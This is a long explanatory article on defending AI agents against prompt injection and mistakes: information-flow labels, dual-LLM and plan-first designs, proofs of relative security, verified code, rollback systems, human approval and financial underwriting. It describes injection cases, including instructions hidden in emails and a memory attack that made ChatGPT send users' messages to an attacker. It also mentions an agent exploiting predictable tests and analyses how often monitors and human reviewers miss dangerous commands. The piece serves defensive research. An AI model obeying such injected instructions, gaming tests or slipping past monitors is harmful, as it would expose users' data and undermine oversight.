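A coarse cap, such as a $500 spending limit, doesn't require anyone to judge what the agent is trying to do. It limits the loss equally well whether the cause is a typing error, a fraudulent invoice or a new kind of attack. This works for money because every dollar is worth the same. Emails and deletions vary far more in the damage they do, so limiting their number limits the damage less reliably. A limit of one deletion a day would not have saved PocketOS's database, because the agent erased it with a single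 deletion.

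## Keeping untrusted data from steering actions

A monitor that lets an agent email customers can't distinguish messages the user asked for from messages prompted by instructions in a stranger's email. To tell these apart, the software around the model has to track where each piece of data came from and use that record to decide which actions the data may influence.

### Why training and detection only reduce the risk

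Databases used to have a similar problem, called SQL injection. An attacker would type a database command into a box meant for a name, and the database would run it. Programmers largely fixed this by sending the command and the data separately, so that the database never treats a name as a command. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, doubts that anyone can fix language models the same way. A model receives its instructions and data as one stretch of text and predicts what comes next, with no built-in distinction between the two.

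Developers can train a model to ignore instructions in outside text, mark that text so the model can identify it, or screen it with a detector. These probabilistic defences make a successful injection less likely, but attackers who adapt to a particular defence have often got past it. Deterministic defences use ordinary code to block certain actions, so they still work when the model follows injected instructions. David C advises designers to assume that an attacker can use any tool the agent can, and to constrain the agent with safeguards that don't use a language model.

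Fixed permissions are one such safeguard, but they allow an approved action whatever the agent's reason for taking it. In Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns* (2026), security researcher Ariel Fogel says lists of approved commands have made some attacks easier because the lists already included the commands the attacker needed. He also discusses the "lethal trifecta", a rule of thumb that an agent is in serious danger if it can access private data, read untrusted content and communicate with the outside world. Removing one of these abilities limits the damage, but Fogel says some attacks work with only two.

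### Labels and two rules for tools

Computer scientists have studied information-flow control since the 1970s. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) applies it to agents by giving every piece of data two labels. The integrity label is either trusted or untrusted, and the confidentiality label lists who may read the data. A record from a company's database might be trusted but readable only by staff, while a web page is untrusted and public.

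Anything derived from several sources takes the strictest combination of their labels. It is untrusted if any source is untrusted, and only people who may read every source may read it. If Ann, Bob and Carla may read one document, and Bob, Carla and Dev another, only Bob and Carla may read a summary of both. In symbols, data z derived from x and y has the label ℓ(z) = ℓ(x) ⊔ ℓ(y), where the join ⊔ is this combination. Nobody can reliably tell which parts of a model's input affected its answer, so by default the answer takes the combined label of everything in the model's context.

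These labels can prevent leaks even when nobody is attacking. In an example from Microsoft's *Information-flow control*, Alex asks an agent to handle his unanswered emails. Priya has sent him a preview of the quarterly sales, and Marco, who isn't allowed to see it yet, has written to ask about the numbers. Only Alex and Priya may read Priya's email, and only Alex and Marco may read Marco's. Only Alex may therefore read a reply that draws on both, so the software stops the agent from sending it to Marco without asking.

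Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, describe two rules that they consider sufficient in most practical situations. Under the trusted-action rule, the agent may take a consequential action only if untrusted data influenced neither the decision to take it nor important details such as the recipient. Under the permitted-flow rule, the agent may send data only to people allowed to read it.

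Most consequential actions have to satisfy the trusted-action rule. For tools that send data out, satisfying either that rule or the permitted-flow rule is enough. The agent can therefore send a confidential report to an outsider at the user's request, but after reading a stranger's email, it may send the report only to people already allowed to read it. The attacker might still make the agent send those people something annoying or misleading, so the permitted-flow rule limits what an injection can reveal but doesn't prevent the injection.

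### An email task, step by step

Under these rules, once an agent opens a single email from a stranger, its whole context is untrusted, and it may not make a payment or delete a file for the rest of the task. The usual remedy is the dual-LLM pattern, in which a planner model can call tools but doesn't see untrusted text, and a quarantined model reads that text but has no tools.

Suppose a user asks for a summary of her three latest emails and wants it sent to her manager on Slack. One of the emails contains an instruction to forward her mail to an attacker. Costa and colleagues trace a task like this one through the two models:

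1. The planner sees only the user's request, and asks to read three emails.
2. Ordinary software fetches the emails, labels them untrusted and stores them in a variable. It gives the planner only the variable's name.
3. The planner asks the quarantined model to summarise that variable. The quarantined model reads the emails, including the attacker's instruction. The software stores its answer in a second variable, which is also untrusted.
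4. The planner asks to send the second variable to the manager. The software confirms that the decision to send and the choice of recipient rest only on trusted data. It then replaces the variable's name with the summary and sends it.

The attacker's instruction fails because the only model that read it can't forward anything. The attacker can still spoil the summary, for instance by making the quarantined model return an empty one. A stricter rule could require the text of the message to be trusted as well, but then the agent couldn't send anyone a summary of an outside email.

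Sometimes the planner needs information from the emails before it can continue. If the user wants any meeting request added to her calendar, the planner's next step depends on whether there is one. It can query the quarantined model for a yes or no, receive only that answer, and then have the quarantined model extract the date and time into another variable. The yes or no is also untrusted, but Costa and colleagues suggest allowing it because a single bit is too small to contain an instruction. An attacker could cause a false yes and put a bogus meeting in the calendar, but could probably have done the same by sending a normal meeting request.

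### Planning first, or reading at a price

CaMeL, which researchers at Google and ETH Zurich published in 2025, has the planner write a complete program for the task before the agent reads any untrusted data. The planner can't revise the program after seeing the data. FIDES, built by Costa and colleagues at Microsoft, lets the planner choose one step at a time and open a variable containing untrusted data if it needs to. Opening one makes the planner's context untrusted, so the software blocks consequential actions or asks a person to approve them.

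If a user asks an agent to do whatever is on today's to-do list, CaMeL's planner can't write the program, because it hasn't seen the tasks. With FIDES, the planner can read the list, but each consequential task on it may then need approval. FIDES hides only data that would make the context less trusted. For example, the planner can see the dates and amounts of bank transactions, which an attacker can't easily forge, while the description the sender typed stays in a variable.

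*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser et al., 2025) includes such designs among six patterns meant to make it impossible for untrusted input to trigger a consequential action once the agent has read it.

| Pattern | How it works | What an injection can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never reads the results | Nothing through the results |
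| Plan, then execute | The model fixes its list of tool calls before reading untrusted data | Change the contents of a planned call, such as an email's text |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns a restricted answer, such as yes or no | Falsify the answer about its own document |
| Dual LLM | A planner passes variables to a quarantined model without reading them | Corrupt the value in a variable |
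| Code, then execute | The model writes a program that calls tools and quarantined models | Corrupt a value that the program uses |
| Context minimisation | The software removes the user's request before the model writes its final answer | Influence the steps before the removal |

The last pattern deals with injections in the request itself. If a customer asks a car dealer's chatbot for a quote and adds an instruction to offer a huge discount, the chatbot can turn the request into a database search and then answer using only the results.

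CaMeL follows the code-then-execute pattern, and FIDES extends the dual-LLM pattern. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues doubt that general-purpose agents built on the current kind of language model can offer reliable guarantees. They recommend building agents for narrower jobs, where following one of these patterns reduces the agent's usefulness only a little.

### What the protection costs

According to Kolluri and colleagues, earlier deterministic defences lowered task completion on AgentDojo by up to 30%. The loss varied widely between types of task. The table shows Costa and colleagues' results for GPT-4o without attacks.

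| Tasks | Ordinary agent, no label checks | Ordinary agent with label checks | FIDES with label checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email, calendar and files | 75% | 37% | 59% |
| Travel | 70% | 73% | 41% |
| Banking | 99% | 38% | 53% |
| Slack | 93% | 20% | 48% |

The rules should block some of the lost tasks. About 44% of the banking tasks require the planner to act on what it reads, for example by opening a file and following the instructions in it. An agent that can do this would also follow instructions that an attacker put in a file.

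Other losses come from the model's mistakes. Many travel tools are allowed to run in an untrusted context, so label checks didn't limit the ordinary agent on travel tasks, but GPT-4o often mishandled FIDES's variables. When Costa and colleagues switched to OpenAI's o1, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks instead of 41%. Current models would probably do better.

No attacks succeeded against FIDES when it both hid text in variables and checked labels. When it only hid the text, 21 succeeded because the planner could open a variable and continue as before.

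### Counting human interventions

Kolluri and colleagues argue that comparing completion rates is unfair to deterministic defences. The protected agent has to finish the task alone, while the comparison assumes that the unprotected agent can take any action without approval. In practice, many coding assistants ask a person for approval before running a command or changing a file. A defence that makes some of these requests unnecessary saves people work that completion rates don't measure.

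They propose two autonomy metrics. Human-in-the-loop load (HITL load) is the total number of human interventions needed in the tasks the agent completes. Task completion rate at k (TCR@k) is the share of all tasks it completes with at most k interventions each.

Suppose an agent attempts five tasks. It finishes two without help, one after a single approval and one after four approvals, and it fails the last after three. Its HITL load is 5, because the three approvals on the failed task don't count. TCR@0 is 40%, TCR@1 is 60% and TCR@4 is 80%. Allowing more interventions wouldn't raise the rate further.

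The agent Prudentia uses the same enforcement as FIDES but also shows the planner its context's current label and the rule that applies to each tool, so the planner can avoid plans that would break a rule. Before opening a variable, the planner must give a reason and list the tool calls it intends to make afterwards.

Prudentia can also ask a person to endorse untrusted data. If an email contains ten tasks, the user can read it once and declare it trusted instead of approving ten separate actions. But if the user overlooks a malicious line, the agent may carry out all the tasks without asking again.

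The table gives the AgentDojo results with OpenAI's o3-mini. The figure for Prudentia's load is calculated from the reported 2.9-fold reduction.

| Agent | Completed without human help (TCR@0) | HITL load |
|---|---|---|
| A person approves every consequential action | 24.3% | 48.2 |
| Labels and rules only | 35.5% | 32.4 |
| FIDES | 50.1% | 18.8 |
| Prudentia | 59.1% | About 17 |

Prudentia therefore completed up to 9 percentage points more tasks than FIDES without human help. The largest reduction in interventions came with another model, o4-mini, where the load fell from 36.8 to 19.2. The load counts only completed tasks, and Prudentia completed slightly fewer in that test (73.2% against 75.7%), but that difference is much too small to explain why the load nearly halved.

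On WASP, a benchmark of attacks on agents that use simulated GitLab and Reddit sites, Prudentia needed no interventions and blocked every attack. With all four models tested, it also completed at least as many tasks as the unprotected agent, because the planner never saw the text meant to distract it. These tasks suit the method unusually well because the agent only had to post a comment or upvote a post, so it never needed to read untrusted text to decide what to do next.

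Both metrics depend on a person approving the right requests and rejecting the wrong ones, which people often fail to do. They also count any action that passes the label checks as needing no review. That is reasonable for prompt injection, but a reviewer might also have caught ordinary mistakes in those actions.

### A proof that injections add no leaks

Under a strict definition of security, nothing an attacker receives may depend on the user's private data. Few useful agents could meet this definition. An assistant that sends its user's free times to anyone who requests a meeting would fail, even though the user wants it to share them.

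*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) instead compares the agent with an imaginary reference agent that follows the same plan under the same monitor, but whose model never obeys untrusted content. A leak occurs when an attacker sends the same messages in two runs with different user secrets and can tell the runs apart. The real agent is relatively secure if, whenever it lets an attacker distinguish two secrets, the reference agent would too, perhaps in reply to a different message.

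An injection that makes the assistant send its user's calendar leaks nothing extra, because a genuine meeting request would have revealed the same calendar. If the injection also makes the assistant send a password reset code, that is a leak, because the reference agent would never send the code.

Dongol's main theorem is about a fence, a rule that takes tools away from the agent. If the monitor permanently revokes every tool that an injection could call, and does so by the time the agent first reads untrusted content, then the agent is relatively secure, whatever its plan. For example, suppose Alice's agent looks up her account number and then summarises an email that tells it to open a web address containing the number. The request fails if the monitor revoked the web tool when the agent read the email.

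The proof matches each run of the real agent with a run of the reference agent. When the real agent makes an injected call, the monitor blocks it with no visible effect, and the reference agent waits. All their other steps are the same, so the attacker sees the same messages from both. The proof doesn't depend on how persuasive the injection is.

An agent has to lose its web tool before it holds both untrusted content and private data. If it reads an untrusted email, then an account number, and then loses the tool, an injection in the email can make it send out the number before the tool is gone. Revoking the tool between the two reads is also too late if the agent's memory already holds private data from an earlier task.

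Restricting an agent's tools also blocks legitimate work. For example, an agent that loses its email tool after reading a message can't reply to it. This isn't a failure under relative security, because the reference agent loses the tool too, so even a monitor that refused every request would pass the test.

### What the theorem assumes

For the theorem to hold, ordinary software must run the plan, and every tool call and piece of untrusted content must pass through the monitor. The attacker must not see refused requests, for instance in an error message, or learn anything from the timing of the agent's messages. The theorem also excludes tools whose reply depends on the request, such as a search engine run by the attacker, who could read the query before choosing the reply.

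Each injected instruction must cause a single tool call, because an injected program could overwrite a variable that the plan later sends, and the fence wouldn't stop the plan's own message. The times when the model follows injected instructions must also be fixed in advance, so they can't depend on the user's secrets or on what the monitor has refused.

An agent that handles one request after another eventually needs its tools back. Dongol proves a version of the theorem in which the monitor restores them at the start of each session, as long as the new session clears everything the model kept from untrusted content. Long-term memory can break this condition. In an attack called SpAIware, a web page made ChatGPT save an instruction to its memory, and in later conversations the instruction made it send the user's messages to the attacker. Dongol shows that the guarantee holds again if the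 monitor also treats the memory as untrusted. *SPA* (2026) addresses the same problem by keeping the labels attached to stored data from one request to the next.

The definition of relative security can also be too permissive. For example, an agent might tell anyone who guesses a PIN whether the guess is right. An injection that makes the agent reveal the whole PIN adds no leak under the definition, because for any two PINs, some guess would distinguish them. Dongol's fence theorem avoids this problem because fenced agents also satisfy a stricter version of the definition.

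Dongol used Isabelle/HOL, a program that verifies mathematical proofs, to check the theorem and verdicts on 25 small example agents. Ten are secure, nine leak, and six are secure only under certain conditions, such as the attacker not seeing refused requests. Most of the ten secure verdicts cover only the attack in their own example, so they don't show that a whole type of defence works.

Some leaks are easy to overlook. In one example, the monitor allows a single outgoing message but doesn't restrict which one, so the injection uses it to send the reset code before the agent can send its planned reply. In another example, a program with labels like CaMeL's sends "1" or "0" depending on the quarantined model's answer. The label check allows both because they are public constants, but an attacker who controls the answer can use them to learn something private. Dongol didn't model CaMeL's stricter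 mode, which is designed to prevent this.

### Approving a tool or an exact call

Unlike a fence, an approval lets the agent use a tool after reading untrusted content. But its safety depends on what the person approves. Suppose Alice's agent reads an email, shows her a reply and asks for permission to send it. If her approval allows any single use of the email tool, an injection can make the agent send her private data first. That uses up the approval, so her reply is never sent.

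If Alice approves the exact call, including its recipient and text, the monitor refuses anything different. Every reply she approves still goes out. Dongol proves that this is relatively secure against injected messages as long as the model doesn't obey them forever.

An attacker who can time the messages may still learn a little. If Alice's private data happens to match the approved reply, the injected copy can leave slightly earlier than planned, and the attacker learns that the two are the same. This is unlikely to matter for a long email, but it could matter if both are a plain yes or no.

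### What stays uncovered

None of these methods corrects the model's own mistakes. In one AgentDojo task, a user asks the agent to change a password if there has been a suspicious transaction. Costa and colleagues found that the planner sometimes judged a transaction suspicious from its size alone and changed the password without reading the description. This counted as a success, but the label checks would also have allowed the change if the transaction had been an ordinary rent payment.

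Wrong labels can also defeat the checks. Microsoft added FIDES to its Agent Framework, a toolkit for building agents, as an experimental feature in May 2026. According to Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026), the framework treats a tool's data as trusted and public if the developer forgets to label the tool. If that tool reads email, strangers' messages could influence consequential actions. Microsoft is considering making untrusted the default, which would be safer but would block more work until developers labelled their tools.

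Even when data is labeled correctly, false content can get through wherever the rules allow untrusted data. A firm might let its agent take the payment amount from an invoice but require the supplier's account number to come from the firm's own records. An attacker then can't redirect the money, but a dishonest supplier can still bill $40,000 for a $400 job. The firm could require the amount to come from a trusted source too, but then the agent couldn't rely on the invoice for how much to pay. If the firm keeps using the invoice amount, a spending cap would limit the loss.

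Dongol's theorem doesn't cover harmful acts that leak nothing. If an injection makes an agent delete a database, the attacker may learn nothing from it, so the agent can still be relatively secure. The trusted-action rule covers this case because it depends on what influenced the deletion.

The theorem also excludes agents with no fixed plan, because there is no reference agent to compare them with. One example is a coding agent that runs a test, reads the error message and then decides what to change. FIDES can still protect such an agent, but if the planner has to read an untrusted error message, every later consequential action is blocked unless a person approves it.

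## Checking, delaying and undoing actions

An agent can write a program with a bug or delete the wrong records even if no attacker has influenced it. Software can prevent some of these mistakes from doing harm by checking the agent's work before it takes effect.

Suppose a hospital asks an AI agent for a rota in which every shift has three nurses and nobody works two shifts in a row. Such a rota is hard to write, but a short program can check whether one follows both rules. If the hospital uses only rotas that pass, it will never use one that breaks either rule, however often the agent makes mistakes.

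This works because the checker is sound, meaning it never accepts output that breaks the rules. It may reject some good output, which wastes time but does no damage. A model that gets the rota right one time in ten needs ten attempts on average, but the rota that passes is as certain to meet the rules as one from a perfect model.

A fallible checker offers much less. Let q be the chance that an attempt is right, and f the chance that the checker accepts a wrong one. If the checker accepts every right attempt and the agent retries until something passes, the share of accepted work that is wrong is

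(1 − q)f / (q + (1 − q)f)

If a checker accepts all correct work and 1% of wrong work, about 0.1% of the accepted work is wrong when the model is right 90% of the time, but 8.3% is wrong when the model is right only 10% of the time. A sound checker accepts no wrong work, so none of the accepted work is wrong however often the model errs.

Even a sound checker enforces only the rules someone wrote down. It would approve a rota that gives the same nurse every Sunday night for a year if no rule prohibited that.

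### A verified program and its bugs

In early 2026, Kim Morrison, one of the core developers of the proof language Lean, used Claude Code to build lean-zip, a new version of the compression library zlib. According to *My Lean 4 Experience and the Future of Software* (2026), this took about 660 sessions over two months. The agent also proved that compressing any data under one gigabyte with lean-zip and then decompressing it returns exactly the original. Lean's kernel, a small program that checks every step of a proof, accepted the proof, so nobody has to trust the model that wrote it.

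The theorem doesn't promise that the compressed data is any smaller. A program that returned its input unchanged would satisfy it too.

*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes an attempt to break lean-zip. A Claude agent that didn't know about the proofs ran the program almost 106 million times on automatically generated inputs and found no memory errors in lean-zip's own code. But a 156-byte file whose contents were listed as several exabytes crashed the archive reader, which the proofs didn't cover. The agent also found a memory error in Lean's runtime, the code that every Lean program relies on. Someone who heard that lean-zip was "proved correct" could easily have assumed that no file would crash it.

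The software that checks proofs can also have faults. Anthropic has announced a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 13 million lines of Lean, far too many for anyone to read and check. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) presents a bogus proof, only a few lines long, that Lean also accepted. The bogus proof used an operation that extracts part of a text. When given an extremely distant position, the operation returned an empty text under Lean's logical definition but the whole text in the compiled program. Lean could therefore prove that an empty text equals a non-empty one, and from that contradiction it could prove any statement.

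The bogus proof used an option that relies on Lean's compiler as well as the kernel, and the kernel wasn't at fault. Lean's list of assumptions showed that the proof relied on the compiler. Lean's developers fixed the mismatch within five days. Users can also check a proof with a second kernel, and slides from Lean (2026) list several written independently by other developers.

### Tests and second opinions

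A test suite covers only the cases in it. There are about 10^241 different files of 100 bytes, so testing could never establish what the lean-zip theorem proves. An agent can also exploit predictable tests, as the agent that sped up the key-value store did. But tests run the whole program, including the parts no proof covers, which is how the lean-zip bugs were found.

A second language model can judge things that nobody knows how to formalise, such as whether an email is rude. Anthropic's auto mode for Claude Code uses a model to judge each action. In the experiment where human testers refused 13.6% of dangerous commands, Anthropic found that auto mode blocked 89%. If its misses were independent, an agent that tried three dangerous commands would still get at least one past it about 30% of the time. Auto mode hands over to a person after three blocks in a row, which limits how long an agent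 can keep trying.

The judge may also make the same errors as the model it judges. In *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (2026), models wrote formal specifications for programs, some of which were faulty. Only about a quarter of the faulty programs received a valid specification that matched the original requirement. In a smaller number of cases, the faulty program passed verification, usually because the model had written the program's error into the specification. The proof checker then correctly verified the program against a wrong specification.

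*Verified but Vacuous* (2026) separates three tests: whether the verifier accepts the proof, whether the proof refers to the specification at all, and whether the specification captures what the user wanted. Software can run the first two, but *How Powerful are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?* (2026) notes that ordinary verification tools offer little help with the third, and that even experts overlook subtle errors. It makes sense for a model to write the code and proof, which can be very long, and for people to read the much shorter specification closely.

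### Guaranteed safe AI

A program can check a rota completely because everything that matters is in the list. Whether an action is safe depends on what happens afterwards. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose extending proof to such actions. Their approach has three components:

- a world model, which describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings
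- a safety specification, which defines the acceptable effects
- a verifier, which proves that the system meets the specification according to the world model, or puts an upper limit on the probability that it doesn't

Suppose an agent saves electricity by switching off the cooling in a medicine warehouse, which must stay below 8°C. In the world model, the temperature rises by at most 2°C an hour without cooling. If the warehouse is at 5°C, the verifier accepts a plan to switch off the cooling for one hour, because the temperature can't exceed 7°C. It rejects a plan for two hours.

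If someone leaves the loading door open and the temperature rises by 6°C in an hour, the medicine spoils even though the proof is still correct. In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Dickson objects that proofs apply to systems of symbols, not to the physical world. His example is the Perseverance rover, whose engineers used formal tools to show that bugs wouldn't make its landing software fail, but proved nothing about the landing itself. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis attributes only about 20% of the risk to software, so perfect software would cut the failure rate from roughly 50% to 40%.

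Dalrymple and colleagues reply that the world model should include its own uncertainty. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a guarantee over n steps holds with probability at least (1 − ε)^n. For the warehouse, if ε is 0.1% per hour, the guarantee holds for a week with probability at least 84%. But nobody can prove the value of ε, so the firm would have to estimate it from experience, and the estimate would have all the weaknesses of a failure rate measured by testing.

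Ammann argues in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* that a world model can be vague as long as it is never wrong. The warehouse's model could allow for a rise of 6°C an hour, which would cover the open door, but then the agent could hardly ever switch off the cooling. She also suggests a runtime monitor that compares events with the model's predictions and switches to a cautious backup when they differ. The guarantee depends on the model being right, and a monitor can check that, so a critic commenting on her essay goes too far in objecting that monitoring would be pointless if the guarantee were real. But a monitor helps only if it detects the problem in time and a safe backup exists. In the warehouse, a thermometer could trigger a backup that turns the cooling back on, but there is no such backup for a passport copy that has already been sent.

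The two sides also disagree about what needs proving. Dickson argues that predicting whether a new DNA sequence is harmful would require simulating a human body for years, whereas in 2022 researchers could simulate a single simplified cell for 20 minutes. Steve Omohundro, one of Dalrymple's co-authors, answers that a DNA synthesis machine only has to refuse sequences that aren't on an approved list. That is much more feasible, but whoever draws up the list still has to judge which sequences are safe. Dalrymple and colleagues also point out that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that they at least write theirs down. This is a real advantage because people can then examine the assumptions, but some may still be false.

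Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) backs this work with £59 million. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple, who then ran the programme, says it stopped funding specialised AI models because general ones were likely to gain the needed skills anyway. The agency moved £18 million from those models to tools for modelling and proof. In May 2026, Ammann made cybersecurity the first application in the programme's revised plan, *Safeguarded AI*, and judged international agreement on verified gatekeepers less likely. The programme also dropped a planned second round of projects on physical systems, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*.

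ARIA attributes these changes to rapid AI progress, so they don't show that world models have failed. But they move the programme towards software, where even critics see promise. Hatfield-Dodds, in *Formal Verification is Overrated*, broadly supports using AI to write verified software, though not as a substitute for other safety work. Ammann herself considers the approach unsuitable for chatbots, because nobody can formally specify safe natural language. The same problem applies to an agent that writes emails.

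### A database migration in stages

When nobody can prove that an action is safe, software can still delay it until its effects are visible. Suppose a firm asks an agent to split the "full name" column in its database of 80,000 customers into first and last names.

1. Software restores the latest backup into a separate database and gives the agent access only to this copy. The agent writes a script and runs it there. This step also shows that the backup works.
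2. Ordinary code compares the copy before and after. The script has filled in both names for 78,800 customers and deleted the other 1,200, whose names are a single word. The agent corrects the script and tries again on a fresh copy, and this time the comparison shows no deletions.
3. Software stores the exact script and waits until the evening. It also holds 80,000 emails that the change would trigger, telling customers that someone has edited their details. During the day an engineer reads the comparison, cancels the emails and approves the script.
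4. Software makes a new backup, stores it away from the database, and confirms that the database's structure hasn't changed since the test. It then runs the script as a single transaction, so either every change takes effect or none does. If the script tries to delete any customer, the whole transaction fails.
5. The firm keeps the old column up to date for 30 days. If a fault appears, its programs can go back to using that column. Restoring the backup instead would erase every order placed since the migration.

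Deleting the old column after 30 days is a separate decision. By then the firm has had a month to find mistakes, but it can't easily reverse the deletion.

### Reversible, compensable and irreversible actions

*POLAR* (2026) uses a standard definition from planning research, under which an action is reversible if some sequence of further actions restores the original state. Other actions are compensable, meaning a later action can make up for them at some cost. In 1987, database researchers described this approach using what they called a "saga", a series of steps in which each step is paired with another that compensates for it.

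*Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) also separates actions that software can delay from those that take effect immediately. The table combines the two distinctions.

| Type of action | Example | What the software does | If the task fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delayable | Writing a local file | Stores the change until the task is complete | Discards the change |
| Reversible | Editing a database record | Lets it happen and saves the old value | Restores the old value |
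| Compensable | Booking a hotel with a cancellation fee | Lets it happen and records how to cancel | Cancels and pays the fee |
| Irreversible | Sending an email or transferring money | Holds it until every other step is ready | Never sends it |

If an agent books a hotel and a car but can't get a flight, the software cancels the bookings and discards the unsent confirmation email. It holds the email until every booking succeeds because no software can take back a sent email. The user bears any loss from an irreversible action that turns out to be wrong, unless someone else has agreed to pay.

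The same action can belong to different types in different systems. Railway's delay made deleting a volume reversible for 48 hours. Compensation can also become harder with time. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) warns that when several agents work at once, undoing one agent's actions may require changing what the others have done.

Someone also has to decide how to undo each action. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) criticises an earlier system, SagaLLM, for leaving this decision to a language model, which can choose the wrong remedy or invent its details. Having developers write and test the remedy beforehand is safer. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, found some form of rollback in only 27 of 435 works.

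### How well rollback works

*Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that makes an agent's file changes in a hidden copy and holds its messages in an outbox. When the task is finished, the system checks everything together, then either applies the changes and sends the messages or discards them all. The researchers compared it with Git, the version-control tool most programmers use, on five scripted tasks in which an agent makes a mess of its files.

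| Method | Median time to roll back | File differences left (median) | Trials where work could resume |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cordon | 4.2 ms | 0 | 15 of 15 |
| Git restore | 11.0 ms | 73 | 0 of 15 |
| Git reset | 12.3 ms | 73 | 0 of 15 |
| Git reset and clean | 21.7 ms | 0 | 12 of 15 |

Git did badly because it restores only the files it tracks, and even the most thorough method didn't restore file permissions. Fifteen successes on five tasks are too few to show that Cordon rarely fails.

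Cordon also stopped all 45 harmful workflows in another test, while simpler defences stopped 14. The researchers designed these workflows around the kinds of harm that Cordon checks for, so the perfect score is weak evidence about other kinds. When a reviewer approved everything, the average task took 31.4 seconds, including the wait for approval, instead of 25.6. On two sets of ordinary tasks, the agent did about as well with Cordon as without it.

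Mohammadi and colleagues tested Atomix on customer-service tasks from tau-bench, giving each tool call a 30% chance of failing. The agent completed 57% of the tasks without leaving errors behind, compared with 0–7% for most other recovery methods. Returning the agent to a saved checkpoint did about as well, at 53%, but this can't retract an email that has already been sent. In a separate test, Atomix blocked all 500 emails that shouldn't have gone out and sent all 500 that should have.

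These results depend on every action passing through the system and on developers labelling each tool correctly. If a developer labels a payment as reversible, Atomix lets it through immediately. Delaying actions also doesn't guarantee that they will all succeed or all fail. If a task ends with two bank transfers and the second fails, the first has already gone through.

### Human approval as a fallible check

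In the migration, an engineer had to approve the script, but a person can miss an error, as a model can. In the Anthropic experiment, the human testers refused only six of the 116 dangerous commands that auto mode let through. Requiring approval from both auto mode and a person would have raised the share of dangerous commands blocked from 89.0% to 89.6%.

People also approve actions they have said they want to review. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), participants wrote their own rules for an agent. Of the 140 rules, 114 told the agent to ask each time. The agent later took 148 actions that exceeded its task, 133 of them with participants' approval. A rule denying all access to private data would have blocked all the overreach involving such data without blocking anything the tasks required.

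*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that failures of user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, the user had switched on automatic approval, and in 31 the user couldn't tell from the approval request what the command would do. For instance, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but the script can contain anything.

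In the user studies reported in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), people reviewing an agent's steps missed small errors with large effects. A new interface that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions helped them find errors faster and made them more confident, but not meaningfully more accurate. The added confidence may lead reviewers to check less carefully next time.

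Asking a reviewer to approve every action can be less safe than asking about only some. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) finds this using a model of a reviewer who pays less attention after each request. The paper didn't test real people, but the Anthropic testers did refuse fewer dangerous commands as their sessions went on.

Approval is most useful for irreversible actions, because a firm can repair other mistakes afterwards. Limiting approval to these actions also gives the reviewer more time for each decision. Someone with ten minutes to review a job of 200 tool calls has three seconds for each. If only two calls are irreversible, and software stages the rest, the reviewer can spend five minutes on each of the two.

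Sending fewer approval requests won't be enough, though, because those testers approved most of the dangerous commands even early in a session. Each request also has to show what the action will do. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) suggests telling users whether they could recover from an action, and POLAR works out how to undo the action and shows the user those steps before they decide. Where possible, ordinary code should produce this description instead of the agent, because an attacker who controls the agent could make it write a reassuring summary. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites research predicting that attackers will do this or wear reviewers down with requests.

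A request to approve a $40,000 payment should show the payee, the amount, the matching invoice, and a warning that the transfer is irreversible. A spending cap should still apply if the reviewer approves the request without reading it.

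## Escrow, collateral and underwriting for agent tasks

A spending cap limits what a firm can lose on a wrong payment, but the firm still bears the loss. Hua and colleagues propose an Agentic Risk Standard, under which the parties use escrow, collateral and underwriting to agree in advance who else will pay. Escrow is money that a third party holds and releases only when agreed conditions are met. Collateral is an asset that the service provider pledges and loses if a covered failure occurs. An underwriter prices a risk and promises to pay for covered losses in return for a premium.

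### Fee-only and fund-involving tasks

The standard's rules depend on what the user could lose. In a fee-only task, such as making a slide deck, escrow is enough because only the fee is at risk. In a fund-involving task, such as a currency exchange, escrow can't protect the funds the user hands over, because the provider has to spend them before there is a result to judge. The user can therefore buy cover for those funds from an underwriter.

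The requestor orders the job, directly or through an assistant agent. The provider's agent does the work, and an evaluator decides whether it meets the agreement. The requestor and the provider sign this agreement before any money moves, and it states the task, payment, acceptance criteria and deadlines. Software turns the text into a hash, a short code that changes if the text does. Every later step must include the hash, so neither side can substitute a different version.

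Money then moves on two tracks. On the fee track, the user's fee goes into escrow. The provider receives it if the evaluator passes the work, and otherwise the user gets it back. The funds track carries the money needed for the task itself, and software releases it only if this condition holds:

(assistant's signature AND (underwriter's approval OR user's signature)) AND (cover OR user's override)

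An assistant can never release its user's funds alone. It can release them together with the underwriter, but only after the user has paid for cover or signed an override, which is a statement accepting the whole risk. If the user orders the job in person, the assistant's signature isn't required. Payment mandates can show that the user authorised a job, but they don't determine who bears the loss if it goes wrong.

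### A $10 currency exchange

Hua and colleagues illustrate the rules with a user called Andy, who wants to exchange $10 for Canadian dollars.

1. Andy's assistant offers a fee of $0.50. The provider asks for $2, and both sides sign an agreement at that price.
2. The $2 goes into escrow.
3. The underwriter offers cover for a premium of $0.20, provided that the provider posts $1 of collateral. Andy pays the premium and the provider posts the collateral.
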